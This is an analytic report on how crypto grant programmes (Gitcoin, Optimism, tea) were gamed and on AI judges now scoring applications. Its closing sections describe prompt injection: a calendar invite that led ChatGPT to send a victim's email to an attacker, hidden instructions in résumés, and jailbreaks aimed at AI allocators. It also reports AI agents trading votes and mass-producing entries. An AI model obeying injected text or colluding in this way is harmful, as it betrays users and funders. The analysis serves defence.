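For round 15, in September 2022, Gitcoin replaced its model with a set of separate scores for each user, and squelched 9,176 of 39,758 donors. Gitcoin's *GR15 Fraud Report* put the fraud tax at $285,000. Squelching cost 26 projects more than $1,000 each, while 68 gained more than $1,000 each and many others gained smaller sums. Gitcoin considered this consistent with a few bad actors taking money from many projects. But squelching would produce the same pattern if the flagged donors were genuine but concentrated on a few projects, because the pool is fixed and the other projects share what those few lose.

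The investigators had stronger evidence when they looked at the projects. They found a sybil ring of 33 projects with about $250,000 in matching between them, almost as much as the whole fraud tax for the round, though the two figures may overlap. Around this time, Gitcoin publicly thanked a grant reviewer for spotting "a massive sybil ring", probably this one. A ring of owners has to collect its winnings through projects, so investigators can compare the projects' applications and accounts. Airdrop farmers leave much less to investigate because they don't need a project of their own. In round 14, Gitcoin estimated that investigating projects had saved $80,000 in matching, more than eleven times what the work cost.

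Reviewers could be wrong about projects too. On 9 September a reviewer removed a project called Fileverse from the round, and Gitcoin reinstated it within 24 hours. According to Gitcoin's *Fileverse Grant Deactivation*, Fileverse's team was upset because early donations can have an outsized effect on the final total, and because the community might now think Fileverse had cheated.

In Round 15, Gitcoin could also compare squelching with Passport, its identity check. *Insights from GR15 Identity analysis* reports that 58% of squelched users had a Passport, and that higher identity scores did not reliably go with fewer squelched accounts. It concluded that Passport could not work as a defence on its own. But many of the squelched users may have been genuine, in which case Passport was right about them. Without a list of true sybils, the comparison cannot show which method was wrong.

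### GG20 and after

In 2024, Gitcoin excluded 42.39% of participating wallets from matching in its twentieth round, GG20. They had given 22.55% of the donated dollars, so the average excluded wallet gave about 40% as much as the average remaining wallet. Gitcoin's *GG20 Program Round Matching Results* attributes the exclusions to a new Passport model, which compares a wallet's transaction history with those of known human and sybil wallets. Gitcoin no longer excluded accounts by hand or in secret, and it published the code behind the payouts. It acknowledged that the model sometimes mistakes new users, or people with few transactions on Ethereum's main network, for sybils.

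The 6.4% figure for round 11 and the 42.39% figure for GG20 measure different things, so they don't show a sevenfold increase in cheating. The first estimates the share of Gitcoin accounts that human reviewers would call sybils. The second is the share of wallets that a model excluded, rightly or wrongly. It is more like the share of flagged accounts, which in round 14 was 35.8% when the estimated sybil share was 22.1%. The estimates from rounds 11 to 14 also come from changing groups of reviewers. Eight people with little training made 1,400 evaluations in round 11, while 37 people, some with experience from the previous round, made 12,000 in round 13. Better reviewers may find more sybils even if there are no more than before. The percentage also depends on what is counted. In round 15, the squelched accounts were 23% of donors, but they made 33% of the donations and gave 17% of the money.

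Sprayed donations continued in GG20. One project owner complained of about 46 nearly identical donations, worth about $46 in total, that had arrived within a short time. The sender or senders seemed to be giving to 100 projects at once. The owner's project had received one of the lowest matching rates in the round, and the owner suspected that these donations were the cause. Gitcoin replied that over 80% of the project's donors had passed the Passport model, and suggested that the round's discount for similar donors had reduced the project's matching. Other owners were angry that they were behind projects with far fewer donors. Gitcoin answered that fake accounts and airdrop farmers had inflated the donor counts, so a project could look more popular during the round than it was.

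*Gitcoin Grants 23* (Gitcoin, 2025), which covers GG23, held a year later, credits the same two defences with Gitcoin's most trusted results so far, but does not report what share of wallets they excluded. GG23's open-source quadratic rounds had 9,991 donors, compared with 28,393 in GG20. Some of the missing donors may have been airdrop farmers who had lost interest, but the donor counts can't show how many.

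## How were retroactive rewards gamed?

Optimism's retroactive rounds had no donors to fake, so applicants who wanted a bigger reward had to improve their evidence of impact or win over the badgeholders who voted on rewards. Honest applicants did both too, which made fraud harder to tell from self-promotion than in Gitcoin's rounds.

### Vague claims and overworked voters

In round 2, held in early 2023, anyone could nominate a project, and many teams nominated themselves. Teams then described their own impact and funding. According to Optimism, most told a story about what they hoped to achieve and listed their funding sources without amounts. Optimism attributed this to its short form, which gave applicants little guidance. Badgeholders couldn't judge past impact from these answers, even if they were honest.

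Round 2 divided the pool in proportion to the tokens that badgeholders assigned, so each of the 69 ballots was worth about 145,000 OP. A friendly voter could bring a project about 1,450 OP by giving it 1% of their ballot. All 195 projects received something, although the median badgeholder voted for only 30.

Optimism also tried paying individual contributors to an Ethereum upgrade. Some Ethereum developers objected that this would draw people towards visible, popular work, as Goodhart's law predicts. One wondered whether to choose future tasks based on what interested Optimism.

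Round 3, later that year, was much larger. *RetroPGF 3*, a review published by Optimism, counts 1,594 applicants (Cuesta Cañada, 2024). Badgeholders examined 1,035 applications that had drawn complaints and excluded 967. Submitting spam cost almost nothing, and many of the excluded applications probably came from airdrop farmers, because the application period opened shortly after Optimism had given away tokens.

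That still left 643 applicants for 145 badgeholders. The median badgeholder spent 16 hours on the round, enough to give each applicant about 90 seconds. Applicants chose their own measures of impact, so badgeholders could not easily compare applicants, and some applicants picked vanity metrics, which look impressive but are poor measures of usefulness.

A project needed votes from 17 badgeholders to receive anything, and its reward then depended on the median of those votes. The seventeenth vote could be worth a lot, since the median successful project received about 45,000 OP. Applicants messaged badgeholders in large numbers. In a small, unrepresentative poll, badgeholders reported receiving more than 15 private messages each. One participant noted that a project sure of its 17 votes should instead campaign only among its fans, because lukewarm supporters would lower the median. Others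 complained that the process was a popularity contest.

Badgeholders could also publish lists of suggested votes to save each other work, and could include their own projects in them, though Optimism recommended that they disclose this. Cuesta Cañada reports a few cases in which badgeholders abused the lists to promote their own applications.

The spam and the abused lists are the only clear misconduct in this account. Writing to voters was a nuisance, but it was open self-promotion. One badgeholder accused a project of reporting money it had received while hiding OP it was due to receive a year later. If true, that was deception, but the badgeholder did not name the project. The review calls for more research into collusion and bribery but describes no bribes or traded votes.

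### What a voting rule can prevent

Optimism's first round used quadratic voting, in which a project's share depends on the sum of the square roots of the tokens each voter assigns to it. Round 2 used the mean, and rounds 3 and 4 used versions of the median. *Evaluating Voting Design Vulnerabilities for Retroactive Funding* (Yu, Gao and colleagues, 2025), which the Optimism Foundation partly funded, examines how voters could abuse each rule. Its model has a fixed list of projects and a fixed set of voters, who have equal numbers of tokens and can't vote from a second wallet. The attackers are therefore real voters who make a deal, or projects that organise their supporters.

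Suppose two badgeholders have 100 tokens each, and each cares only about a different project. If they vote separately, each adds √100 = 10 to their favourite. If both split their tokens equally between the two projects, each project gets √50 + √50 ≈ 14.1. The deal multiplies their influence by √2, and Yu and colleagues prove that no other split does better for such a pair. Under quadratic funding, the same deal doubles their influence, because the formula also squares the sum. Larger rings gain more. By the same arithmetic, 25 voters who spread their tokens evenly over their 25 favourite projects multiply their influence by five. As with reciprocal backing in quadratic funding, such deals hold only if the partners expect to meet again, so Yu and colleagues suggest changing the voters often.

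Trading votes gains nothing under the mean, because two votes of 50 add up to the same as one vote of 100. But if the mean or median ignores voters who give nothing, opponents can lower a project's result by giving it a tiny amount. Five such votes cut the mean of a project with 20 supporters by a fifth. The median can fall much further. Suppose a project has four votes near zero and four of 100, so its mean and median are both about 50. One more vote near zero reduces the mean to about 44 and the median to almost nothing.

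Optimism's round 3 ignored zeros when it took the median, but an opponent could still cast a tiny vote to pull a project's median down. That vote also counted towards the 17-vote quorum, so an opponent who misjudged a project's support could accidentally help it qualify if it had only 16 votes.

Yu and colleagues then simulated 10,000 rounds with 133 voters and 374 projects. Their score is the sum of the squared changes in the projects' shares relative to the sum of the squared original shares. A score of zero means the attack changed no project's share.

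| Rule | Score when a few voters collude | Score when projects organise supporters |
|---|---|---|
| Quadratic | 0.013–0.018 | about 0.25 |
| Mean | 0.4–0.5 | 9,050–9,250 |
| Median | 0.04–0.07 | 9,140–9,300 |

They tentatively recommend quadratic voting. The comparison in the last column, where the other two rules look far worse, is unfair because the published formulas for the mean and median also make voters outside the attack give every project a tiny vote, while the formula for quadratic voting keeps those voters' honest preferences. A score near 9,200 is roughly what would result if four projects shared the whole pool equally. No small group could achieve that under the mean, because ten of 133 voters control less than 8% of the tokens. The first column is better evidence for quadratic voting, though all its scores are small.

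Applicants can exploit the median too, by splitting their work into several entries. Carl Cervone, a co-founder of Open Source Observer, describes this incentive in *Lessons learned from two years of Retroactive Public Goods Funding* and the discussion below it. In round 5, in 2024, many badgeholders wanted to give every useful project something and were wary of giving any project more than 10%. Cervone recalls that a small project might end up with a median of 1–2% and a large one with 3–5%. A large project that entered as five small ones could collect 5–10%. He doesn't name any project that did this.

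Even without a deal, one voter can gain by exaggerating. *A Social Choice Analysis of Optimism's Retroactive Project Funding* (Briman, Talmon and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the votes are averaged. One voter wants to divide the pool 75–25 between two projects, and another wants 0–100, so the result is 37.5–62.5. If the first voter claims to want 100–0, the result becomes 50–50, which is closer to the 75–25 split that voter wants.

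To remove this incentive, Briman and colleagues propose moving phantoms, a rule that Rupert Freeman and colleagues devised in 2019. It builds on the median, because a voter who already asks for more than the median can't raise it by asking for even more. But the projects' medians may not add up to the pool. If three voters each give everything to a different project, every median is zero and the money stays unspent.

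The moving phantoms method adds imaginary votes, called phantoms, to the real votes on each project. There is one more phantom than there are voters, and every project gets the same set. The phantoms start at zero and rise until the projects' median votes add up to exactly the pool. In the version that Briman and colleagues prefer, they rise one after another. Suppose three voters each give everything to a different project. There are then four phantoms, and they stop when two have reached 100%, the third is at 33.3% and the fourth is still at zero. Each project has seven votes: 100, 100, 100, 33.3, 0, 0 and 0. The median is 33.3, so each project gets a third of the pool.

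Under this version, called majoritarian phantoms, no voter can gain by misreporting or lose by taking part. It also minimises the total distance between the result and the ballots, which Briman and colleagues assume is what voters care about. But it doesn't protect minorities. If two of three voters give everything to one project, that project gets the whole pool. Another version, independent markets, would reserve a third of the pool for the remaining voter's favourite, but it follows the ballots less closely overall.

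In simulations based on round 4, the majoritarian phantoms rule made bribery more expensive and reduced the influence of any single voter. It was often not statistically significantly better than Optimism's median rules at recovering the projects' assumed true value. Its guarantee against misreporting covers only a voter acting alone. Briman and colleagues don't model what happens between badgeholders before the vote, so the guarantee doesn't cover lobbying or deals. Voting rules also can't verify whether the evidence is true.

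### Optimism's turn to metrics

In round 4, badgeholders voted on metrics of blockchain activity instead of on projects. They found this much easier, according to Cervone, and generally thought the top projects received fair rewards, but the metrics didn't measure quality. Optimism returned to votes on projects in round 5, then based its 2025 rewards on formulas.

*Analyzing the impact of Retro Funding Season 7* (Cervone, 2025) examined the part of the programme for applications that run on Optimism's family of networks. By July, 200 of 325 applicants had received 6.6 million OP. The formula rewarded transactions, users and the value of users' deposits, among other things. Average deposits in the applicants' projects rose by $800 million between January and June, but two large projects accounted for more than $1 billion of inflows. Without those two, the funded projects' deposits fell by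 $235 million. Some of the growth probably came from money that was already on the networks. A project can therefore raise its score by drawing deposits from another project on the networks, without increasing total deposits.

Transactions were also becoming cheap to produce. In June the funded projects generated 131 ETH (Ethereum's currency) in fees, while all the applicants together had 58 million transactions, so a builder could have bought a million transactions for roughly 2 ETH. Cervone reports no case of anyone doing so. He does report that growing teams used the programme's metrics to plan their work. Optimism wanted this, but it also meant that any flaw in the formula could influence what those teams built. In its assessment of the season, Optimism called measuring the quality of blockchain interactions an open research problem.

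The programme shrank soon afterwards. In July 2025, an advisory board first suggested 87 million OP for the coming year, then 20 million for the next season alone, and finally no more than 5 million, down from 16 million the season before. In the discussion under Optimism's *Budget Board Proposal for Retro Funding for Season 8*, GFX Labs, a prominent participant in Optimism's governance, complained about years of "playing whack-a-mole with projects that exploit retro funding". GFX Labs named no projects, and the board's stated reasons for the cut were a weak market and doubts about whether the programme worked. It is unclear whether any of the smaller budget was paid out. Optimism planned monthly payments from August, but a forum participant wrote in January 2026 that retro funding had been closed for six months.

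In January 2026, Optimism announced that it was pausing the rounds and would propose reallocating some or all of the roughly 775 million OP still reserved for them. In June, it indefinitely suspended the Citizens' House, the voting body to which badgeholders had belonged, in *Governance Update #12*. Optimism attributed these decisions to its business strategy and low participation, not to fraud.

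### Fake packages for tea

The clearest case of fabricated evidence comes from tea, a blockchain project designed to reward open-source maintainers with its own token. It opened a test network in early 2024. Maintainers register by adding a small file to a code repository, and no person reviews the software. Swierzy, Pohl and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Susceptibility to Fraud of Monetary Incentive Mechanisms*, worked out how the reward rule, teaRank, operates.

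Programmers publish reusable code in packages, which often depend on other packages. teaRank adapts PageRank, an algorithm that Google developed to rank web pages. It models a person who opens a random package and then, at each step, either moves to one of the packages the current package depends on or starts again from a new random package. A package's score is the share of time this person spends on it. Useful packages score highly because many others depend on them.

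tea keeps the exact settings secret, but Swierzy and colleagues estimate that the chance of starting again is at least 60% at each step. At 60%, a package with 1,000 fake dependents, each of which depends on nothing else, scores about 400 times as high as a package that nobody uses. A script can produce those fakes. tea flags packages with suspiciously many dependents or long chains of them, but anyone can spread the fakes around to stay below its thresholds.

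Many people did something like this on npm, the main public registry of JavaScript packages. Most of the top-ranked projects on tea's test network had since disappeared from npm, or npm had replaced them with a security notice. Those with surviving records had thousands of dependents but fewer than ten downloads a week. Swierzy and colleagues then searched npm for new packages with telltale patterns and found 71,710 fakes, about 2% of the registry. They checked a random sample of 100 by hand and found no mistakes. Some of the fakes contained only a standard template, and others had no JavaScript at all. The fakes also distorted npm's statistics, making up 532 of the 1,000 packages with the most direct dependents.

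Others tried to claim real projects. In the first months, strangers sent hundreds of requests asking the maintainers of popular repositories to accept a file that named the sender as an owner. Then tea tightened its requirements for proving ownership.

In November 2025, Amazon's cloud business, AWS, reported more than 150,000 packages linked to token farming. AWS's *Amazon Inspector detects over 150,000 malicious packages linked to token farming campaign* describes packages that automated tools had published from several accounts, with copied code and circular dependencies. Many contained a program that generated and published more packages in an endless loop, according to SecurityWeek's *Amazon Detects 150,000 NPM Packages in Worm-Powered Campaign*. The security company Sonatype had reported 15,000 packages in April 2024. The two counts use different methods and may overlap, so they don't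 give a reliable growth rate, but the farming clearly continued after its discovery.

AWS calls the packages malicious, although they contain no openly harmful code. It does not say how much the farmers earned. The tokens had no market value when Swierzy and colleagues wrote, so the farmers were faking evidence for a payout they might never receive, much like the airdrop farmers who donated through Gitcoin.

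Other measures of software are no safer from gaming. A maintainer can invent a history of code changes, close old bug reports automatically and use a script to download a package repeatedly. Stars, which GitHub users give to projects they like, are harder to fake because each needs a separate account, but they are cheap to buy. Swierzy and colleagues cite a price of €0.08 per star, or €0.80 for one from an account that GitHub is less likely to detect and remove.

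### Why the Sovereign Tech Fund is harder to cheat

Swierzy and colleagues compare tea with the Sovereign Tech Fund, a German government programme that had €17 million to spend on open-source software in 2024. Applicants explain why their software matters, what work they plan and what it will cost. The fund's technologists assess each application, outside experts review it, and the process can take six months.

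A fraudster with an invented project would have to fake several measures consistently, including years of history. A reviewer might notice that a package has thousands of dependents but hardly any downloads, the pattern that exposed the fakes on tea. Someone posing as a real project's maintainer might get through the review, but the fund pays as recipients reach milestones, and an impostor without access to the code can't deliver the work. A retroactive funder lacks this safeguard because it pays after the work is finished.

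Swierzy and colleagues reached this verdict by reasoning through possible frauds, without submitting fake applications, and the fund keeps details of its assessment private. They think the main remaining risk is that an applicant deceives a reviewer. They therefore advise the fund to rely on its own measurements over the applicant's, and to check whether software it already trusts depends on the applicant's package. Fraudsters can create any number of packages that depend on their own, but they can't easily persuade a respected project to do so.

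Starting from trusted software has a mathematical justification. Swierzy and colleagues cite a proof by Cheng and Friedman that no reputation score can resist fake identities if it uses only the pattern of links and treats every participant alike. A score measured from a chosen starting point can resist them, but somebody has to choose that point, and an honest project that the chosen software doesn't use will score badly.

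## Where have AI judges helped to divide grant money?

Careful human review like the Sovereign Tech Fund's is slow, so several crypto funders have had a language model read applications first. An early tool from Gitcoin (2024) only checked applications against a round's eligibility rules. It found no evidence of a working prototype in one application that Gitcoin's records list as approved. In 2025, models began to score projects for payment.

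### Scores that people reviewed

The Regen Coordination round, part of GG23, funded 50 projects that combine crypto with environmental or local community work. Bryant and Aiyeloja (2025), in *GG23 — AI ImpactQF & Regen Coordination*, put the total matching funds at $96,000. According to Regen Coordination's original forum post, the organisers distributed $90,000 of this through the main method and set aside $6,000 for a separate experiment.

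Each project submitted a Gitcoin application and a record of its activities and results on Karma GAP, a site where grantees report their progress. Two models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.7, each read this material in a fresh session. They wrote a report and scored the project from 1 to 10 on five criteria:

- growth of "regenerative finance", the crypto movement behind the round
- activity on Ethereum and on Celo, a related blockchain
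- local ecological, social and economic impact
- results compared with past funding
- goals and plans

A council from three partner organisations then reviewed the reports. At least three people scored each project, and the average of their scores became its impact score. Half the matching money depended on this score and half on donations. For the donation half, Gitcoin used connection-oriented cluster matching (COCM), its discount for similar donors.

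Payouts varied little between projects. No project received as much as $4,000, and most of those near the bottom got more than $1,000. Impact scores determined half of the money, which averaged $900 per project. If the organisers divided that half in proportion to the scores, and the average score was 6, a project that scored 4 would have received $600 from it, and an extra point would have added about $150. Regen Coordination conceded that the small differences may have under-rewarded the best projects. It may put the impact score inside the quadratic formula in future to widen the differences, which would also increase what a cheat could gain from each extra point.

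Regen Coordination described the arrangement in Vitalik Buterin's words, "AI as the engine, humans as the steering wheel", but it gave no figure for how much the reviewers changed the models' scores. As in the SAGE experiment, reviewers may have followed the draft in front of them, so all three could share the same mistakes. Using two models reduces the effect of one model's quirks, but both read the applicant's account, so an inflated claim could raise both scores. The organisers had published a guide to writing these accounts with AI.

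Nine participants answered a feedback survey about the round. They rated the fairness of the outcome 4.3 out of 5, the lowest of four ratings. Across this round and two regional ones, respondents worried that council members could have projects in their own rounds, and one complained that the evaluation favoured people who could describe their work well in technical language. Such a bias would help a skilled writer with a weak project, even if the application made no false claims.

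One of the regional rounds divided $10,000 among 12 Mediterranean projects, based on AI reports and the organisers' own evaluation. The organisers used the main round's criteria, two of which reward crypto activity. Most projects scored low on those two, so any crypto activity made a large difference to the final score. The choice of rubric therefore moved money between projects without anyone cheating. The organisers concluded that they needed their own rubric, with more weight on social and ecological impact.

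The Token Engineering Commons, a community that funds work on the design of crypto economies, used an AI agent in a retroactive round worth 40,000 DAI (a token designed to be worth one dollar). The round was open to 18 projects that had taken part in a donation round six months earlier. Nine applied, and all nine received money. Of the nine that did not apply, six had told the organisers that their priorities had changed.

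Ten evaluators, including Optimism badgeholders, each set their own weights for 12 categories, then gave the agent two prompts for each project. The agent used the project's Karma GAP milestones and other public information to return a score and a justification for every category. The Commons hoped the agent would limit personal bias, but evaluators could still change the scores before they voted. Many found using the agent more complicated than scoring the projects themselves. The Commons does not name the underlying model.

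These payouts were flat too, ranging from 3,437 to 5,475 DAI. The same nine projects had received between 501 and 8,240 DAI in the donation round. Regen Atlas, which received the least in that round, got 4,076 DAI this time. A project with few donors can therefore gain a lot when evaluators replace donors, but the change doesn't show which result was fairer, because the two rounds measured different things.

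Applicants had a lot of control over the evidence. They chose their own milestones and could rewrite them, and many did so several times. Applicants could therefore set easy targets once they knew what they had achieved. The Commons asked for links to prove that the work was finished, and expected the public record to discourage fakes.

### Electing an AI to spend the money

DeepGov (2025) planned to give AI agents a larger role in GG23. Its design came from Deep Funding, in which competing models propose how to divide money and people check samples of the models' work. With $25,000 from Gitcoin co-founder Kevin Owocki, DeepGov built three "AI politicians" and asked the community to elect one to direct the money.

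Each agent had a written constitution. Panda favoured environmental balance and a fair spread across regions, Luna favoured efficiency and measurable results, and Grant, the "Gitcoin Communist", favoured collective benefit. The constitutions drew on a survey in which people voted on statements about what deserves funding. Participants could also suggest statements, and DeepGov had accepted seven of 15 suggestions by the time it designed the agents. All three agents then read the descriptions of every open-source project in the round and proposed how to divide the pool. DeepGov published their reviews and proposals so that people could challenge them, but it didn't name the model behind the agents in its announcements.

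The early work plan listed protection against sybil voters as something DeepGov could add later. The final rules required a Passport score above 15. Each voter got 100 credits, plus five more for every dollar they had previously donated through Gitcoin. Voting was quadratic, so under the usual square-root rule a newcomer could cast 10 votes, while someone who had donated $1,000 would have 5,100 credits and could cast about 71.

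The agents had published their proposed payouts before the vote, so a project owner could see which agent offered their project the most and campaign for it, without having to influence any agent's judgment. Optimism's badgeholders had chosen between formulas in much the same way.

DeepGov extended the voting deadline from 25 April to 4 May. It is unclear which agent won, or whether DeepGov ever paid out the $25,000. Regen Coordination did use the agents to allocate the $6,000 it had set aside. DeepGov later proposed a successor called DebateArena, in which anyone could create an AI politician. That would let people with a stake in the outcome write the judges as well as choose between them.

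### Hackathons

By 2026, AI judges were also helping to award prizes at hackathons, where programmers build projects in a few days. The Synthesis, an online contest held by the hackathon platform Devfolio, drew 685 projects and offered more than $100,000. Devfolio's *Synthesis Builder Guide* (2026) allowed three days for judging. Each of the 28 sponsors had its own AI judge with its own criteria. The judge that awarded $5,000 on behalf of the cloud company EigenCloud mainly assessed whether an entry could prove what it had done, according to EigenCloud's *3 Verifiable AI Agents That Point To What’s Next*.

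According to Devfolio's *The Synthesis*, AI judges read every project and spent 15 to 20 minutes on each one that reached the shortlist. They inspected the code and compared the written claims with the running software. People then chose the winners. Devfolio concluded that AI judging works when builders can see the rubric, because the process then feels fair. But cheats can also use a visible rubric to work out what to fake, and Devfolio doesn't report testing how well the judges would handle that.

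Devfolio built a more detailed system for another hackathon, Push to Prod, which it describes in Devfolio's *How we built an AI hackathon judge while preserving human taste*. It works in four steps:

1. An AI agent reads the team's description of its project and searches the code for evidence of each claim.
2. The agent writes a report that cites the exact file and line where the code supports or contradicts a claim.
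3. A cheaper model turns the report into scores, and ordinary code calculates the weighted total.
4. Human judges read the evidence, change scores if they disagree, and pick the winners.

Devfolio gives an example assembled from real reports, in which a team claims its software keeps each customer's data separate. The code checks only that a user has logged in, so the AI agent lowers the technical score from 8 to 5. Under this method, a longer and more confident description gives the agent more claims to check. Devfolio admits that copied work, generated filler and impressive-looking but trivial code remain hard to catch. Because the team writes both the description and the code, it controls the claims and most of the evidence.

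In February 2026, Circle, the company that issues the digital dollar USDC, held a contest with no human judges. AI agents entered projects on Moltbook, a social network for agents, and voted on who should receive $30,000. Circle's *Altruist and Adversary* (2026) counts 204 submissions and 1,851 votes, 499 of them for invalid entries. Some agents voted for themselves or voted several times for the same project. Others offered to trade votes, and one offer drew 99 comments.

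The rules made these trades easy, because an agent had to vote for at least five other projects to be eligible for a prize and could promise a partner one of those required votes. Gitcoin project owners who made reciprocal deals, by contrast, each had to risk some money. Circle had not forbidden vote trading, and it does not report whether any trades changed the result. The five-vote rule did change the result. Many agents with leading projects never cast the required votes, and some entries would have won if their agents had followed all the rules.

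It is also unclear how much of this the agents did on their own, because people could get past Moltbook's checks and pose as agents, or tell their agents what to do. Circle asked several chatbots to write a similar offer to trade votes. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused, but GPT-5.2 Thinking wrote one with a warning that it might break the contest's rules, so one model's refusal does little to stop contestants who can switch to another.

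Honest entrants also adapted to their judges. Circle's *Meet the Winners of Our First USDC OpenClaw Hackathon* (2026) notes that many entrants structured their entries so that other agents could read them quickly, and put less effort into telling a story. Agents can also produce entries in bulk. In *When an agent goes rogue at your hackathon*, Hemanth HM describes an automatically judged contest in which one agent created 181 code repositories in 22 hours.

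### A research funder outside crypto

Stanford Impact Labs, which funds research on social problems, receives more than 70 letters of interest a year and shortlists about 15. Its *Responsible AI to Accelerate Research Funding* describes a tournament among the applicants. Several AI agents analyse each proposal and review the related research. Another agent then compares the proposals in pairs and picks the stronger of each pair. More than a thousand of these matches produce a ranking by Elo rating, the chess system that awards more points for beating a stronger opponent. The process took two days and cost about $200, compared with about $3,000 for the usual first review.

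The lab tested the system on more than 200 past applications. The system was about as good as the human first-round reviewers at picking out the proposals that the lab eventually funded. The comparison favoured the humans, because a proposal normally had to get past them to receive funding. The test can't identify good proposals that they wrongly rejected. Most of the applicants also had no reason to expect an AI reader, so the test doesn't show what would happen if they wrote for one.

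In the 2025–26 funding cycle, the lab made its selections as usual but showed the AI reports to key decision-makers before they finalized the shortlist. The reports informed their decisions on borderline proposals. The lab lets applicants opt out of AI review and says people will continue to review every proposal. It is still investigating whether the system disadvantages certain fields or research methods.

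### Did anyone test for manipulation?

None of these funders or contest organisers reports an adversarial test, in which someone submits doctored applications to try to fool the judge. Researchers have run such tests outside live funding rounds. For example, *This is an Excellent Paper* (Wanjura, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026) reports about 40,000 grading trials.

The closest example is a security hackathon called NEBULA:FOG, although it is unclear whether any money depended on its AI judge. Starlog's *Building an Adversarially Hardened AI Judge with Dual-LLM Privilege Separation* says the judge was designed to resist prompt injection. NEBULA:FOG published the judge's scores and comments, and some of the comments mention the number of injection attempts. The judge took a count of zero as a sign of "security awareness" in the top team, but as a sign that another team's injection detection tool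 might not work.

The judge may also have rewarded details it had invented, without any contestant trying to deceive it. Its comments on the two top teams, tied at 8.3 out of 10, praise specific details of their live demonstrations, but according to other comments on the same teams, there was no record of what they had shown.

The lack of reported attacks on grant judges is weak evidence that nobody has tried. Hidden instructions are easy to miss unless someone looks for them, and job applicants already use them. Researchers searched 200,000 résumés from a hiring platform and found hidden instructions to the AI filter in at least 1% of them (Kingery, 2026, *Thwarting Hidden Resume Hacks Targeting AI Hiring Tools*). Grant applicants may cheat more or less often than job seekers. But if 1% of them hid instructions, a round with 50 projects would have about a 60% chance of containing no such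 application, while a contest with 685 entries would have about seven.

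## How do the attacks change when an AI judge scores the work?

On 13 September 2025, Vitalik Buterin predicted on X that if a funder lets an AI allocate money, "people WILL put a jailbreak plus 'gimme all the money'" wherever they can. A jailbreak is text that gets a model to ignore its rules. According to ForkLog's *Vitalik Buterin warns against naive AI governance in crypto*, he was responding to a demonstration by Eito Miyamura, the founder of EdisonWatch. OpenAI had just let ChatGPT connect to other services, including users' calendars and email. In Miyamura's demonstration, an attacker sent the victim a calendar invitation containing instructions for ChatGPT. When the victim asked ChatGPT to check the calendar, it followed the instructions, searching the victim's private email and sending what it found to the attacker. The victim didn't have to accept the invitation. ChatGPT asked for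 permission to act, but Miyamura expected tired users to click "confirm" without thinking.

A grant application resembles that invitation because a stranger writes it and the model has to read it. But Buterin's post is a prediction, since he was reasoning from an email theft rather than an attack on a funding round. CryptoSlate's *Ethereum founder Vitalik Buterin calls ‘AI governance’ a “bad idea”* reports that he also feared handing decisions to AI would soon end in a "big value-destructive splat".

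Someone replying on X proposed using smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain, to limit what the AI may do. That could stop a theft like the one Miyamura demonstrated. It would help less with an AI allocator, because paying the wrong project isn't forbidden. Sreeram Kannan, the founder of the blockchain company EigenLayer, said developers would solve jailbreaks fairly quickly. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre is less hopeful because it thinks language models have no firm boundary between instructions and data.

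Even if Kannan is right, applicants can still game an AI judge in milder ways. Buterin described these as "the AI-facing equivalent of wearing a suit to look impressive and trustworthy" while committing fraud (AMBCrypto's *Why ‘info finance’ is the future, not ‘AI governance,’ per Vitalik Buterin*). A filter that looks for lines demanding full marks would miss a polished, misleading application that contains none. Buterin proposed a market of competing models with human spot checks instead. In February 2026 he again argued against giving AI systems power directly, and suggested personal AI agents that help people vote, according to Live Bitcoin News' *Vitalik Buterin Says DAOs Struggle With Human Attention Scarcity*.

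The attacks on crypto rounds have rough counterparts under an AI judge. The last two columns of this table are inferences from how the two kinds of system work:

| Attack in crypto rounds | Counterpart with an AI judge | What gets cheaper | What gets harder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake donors | Fake applicants, split projects, invented usage | Nobody has to put up a donation | Fake evidence must survive cross-checks |
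| Bribed voters | Insiders who leak the rubric or shape the judge | One person can affect every score | Changes to the rubric can leave a record |
| Campaigning | Writing for the model | Applicants can rehearse on a similar model | Fame and friends count for less |
| Airdrop farming | Mass-produced applications | A model writes the text | Weak applications may earn nothing |

### From fake donors to fake evidence

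An AI judge doesn't add up donors, so fake wallets no longer raise the payout directly, unless the funder still bases part of the payout on donations, as Regen Coordination did. But a project's owner can still use fake wallets as evidence of users, and gains by doing so if the judge gives credit for having, say, 2,000 of them.

Fake users can cost less than fake donors. Someone who splits a donation among fake donors must first have the money to donate, even if it comes back later. In contrast, 1,000 fake GitHub stars cost €80 at the price of €0.08 per star that Swierzy and colleagues cite. Whether those stars raise a project's score depends on the judge's rubric. The people who flooded npm with fake packages were trying to fool a formula, so it is an inference that others would try the same with a language model.

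Gitcoin co-founder Owocki expects fake applicants to multiply. In *AI Agents and Public Goods* (2026), he warns that AI agents can produce convincing identities, track records and signs of popularity in bulk. A fake applicant needs all three, and they used to take time to create.

On the other hand, a thorough AI judge could make inconsistent fakes riskier. A person might check only a few suspicious applicants for the kind of mismatched figures that exposed tea's fake packages, while a program could check every applicant. The program would need to get the download counts from an independent source, because an applicant who supplies both figures can make them match.

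### One project, four applications

An owner can also split one real project into several without tampering with the evidence. Suppose a funder divides the pool in proportion to scores, and a project's score is the square root of its quality. The square root stands for any judge whose scores rise more and more slowly as quality improves.

Work of quality 100 scores 10. If the owner divides it into four parts of quality 25, each part scores 5 and together they score 20. Against nine rivals that score 10 each, the owner's share rises from 10 out of 100 to 20 out of 110:

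| Applications | Quality of each | Combined score | Share of the pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 10 | 10.0% |
| 2 | 50 | 14.1 | 13.6% |
| 4 | 25 | 20 | 18.2% |
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 52.6% |

The work is the same in every row. If all ten owners split their project into four, each owner's share returns to 10% and the judge has 40 applications to read.

The owner gains money from the split as long as each part has a quality above 6.25, because four times √6.25 is 10, the amount the whole project would receive. Splitting could therefore destroy nearly three quarters of the project's quality and still be profitable.

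To find out when splitting does not pay, write s(q) for the score of work with quality q, S for the owner's combined score, and R for the rivals' total. The owner's share is

share = S ÷ (S + R)

which rises whenever S rises. Splitting work into parts a and b therefore pays exactly when the parts score more together than the whole does. It never pays if

s(a) + s(b) ≤ s(a + b) for every a and b

This holds whenever larger projects earn at least as many points per unit of quality as smaller ones. Square-root scoring doesn't meet this condition, since a project of quality 100 earns 0.1 points per unit and a project of quality 25 earns 0.2.

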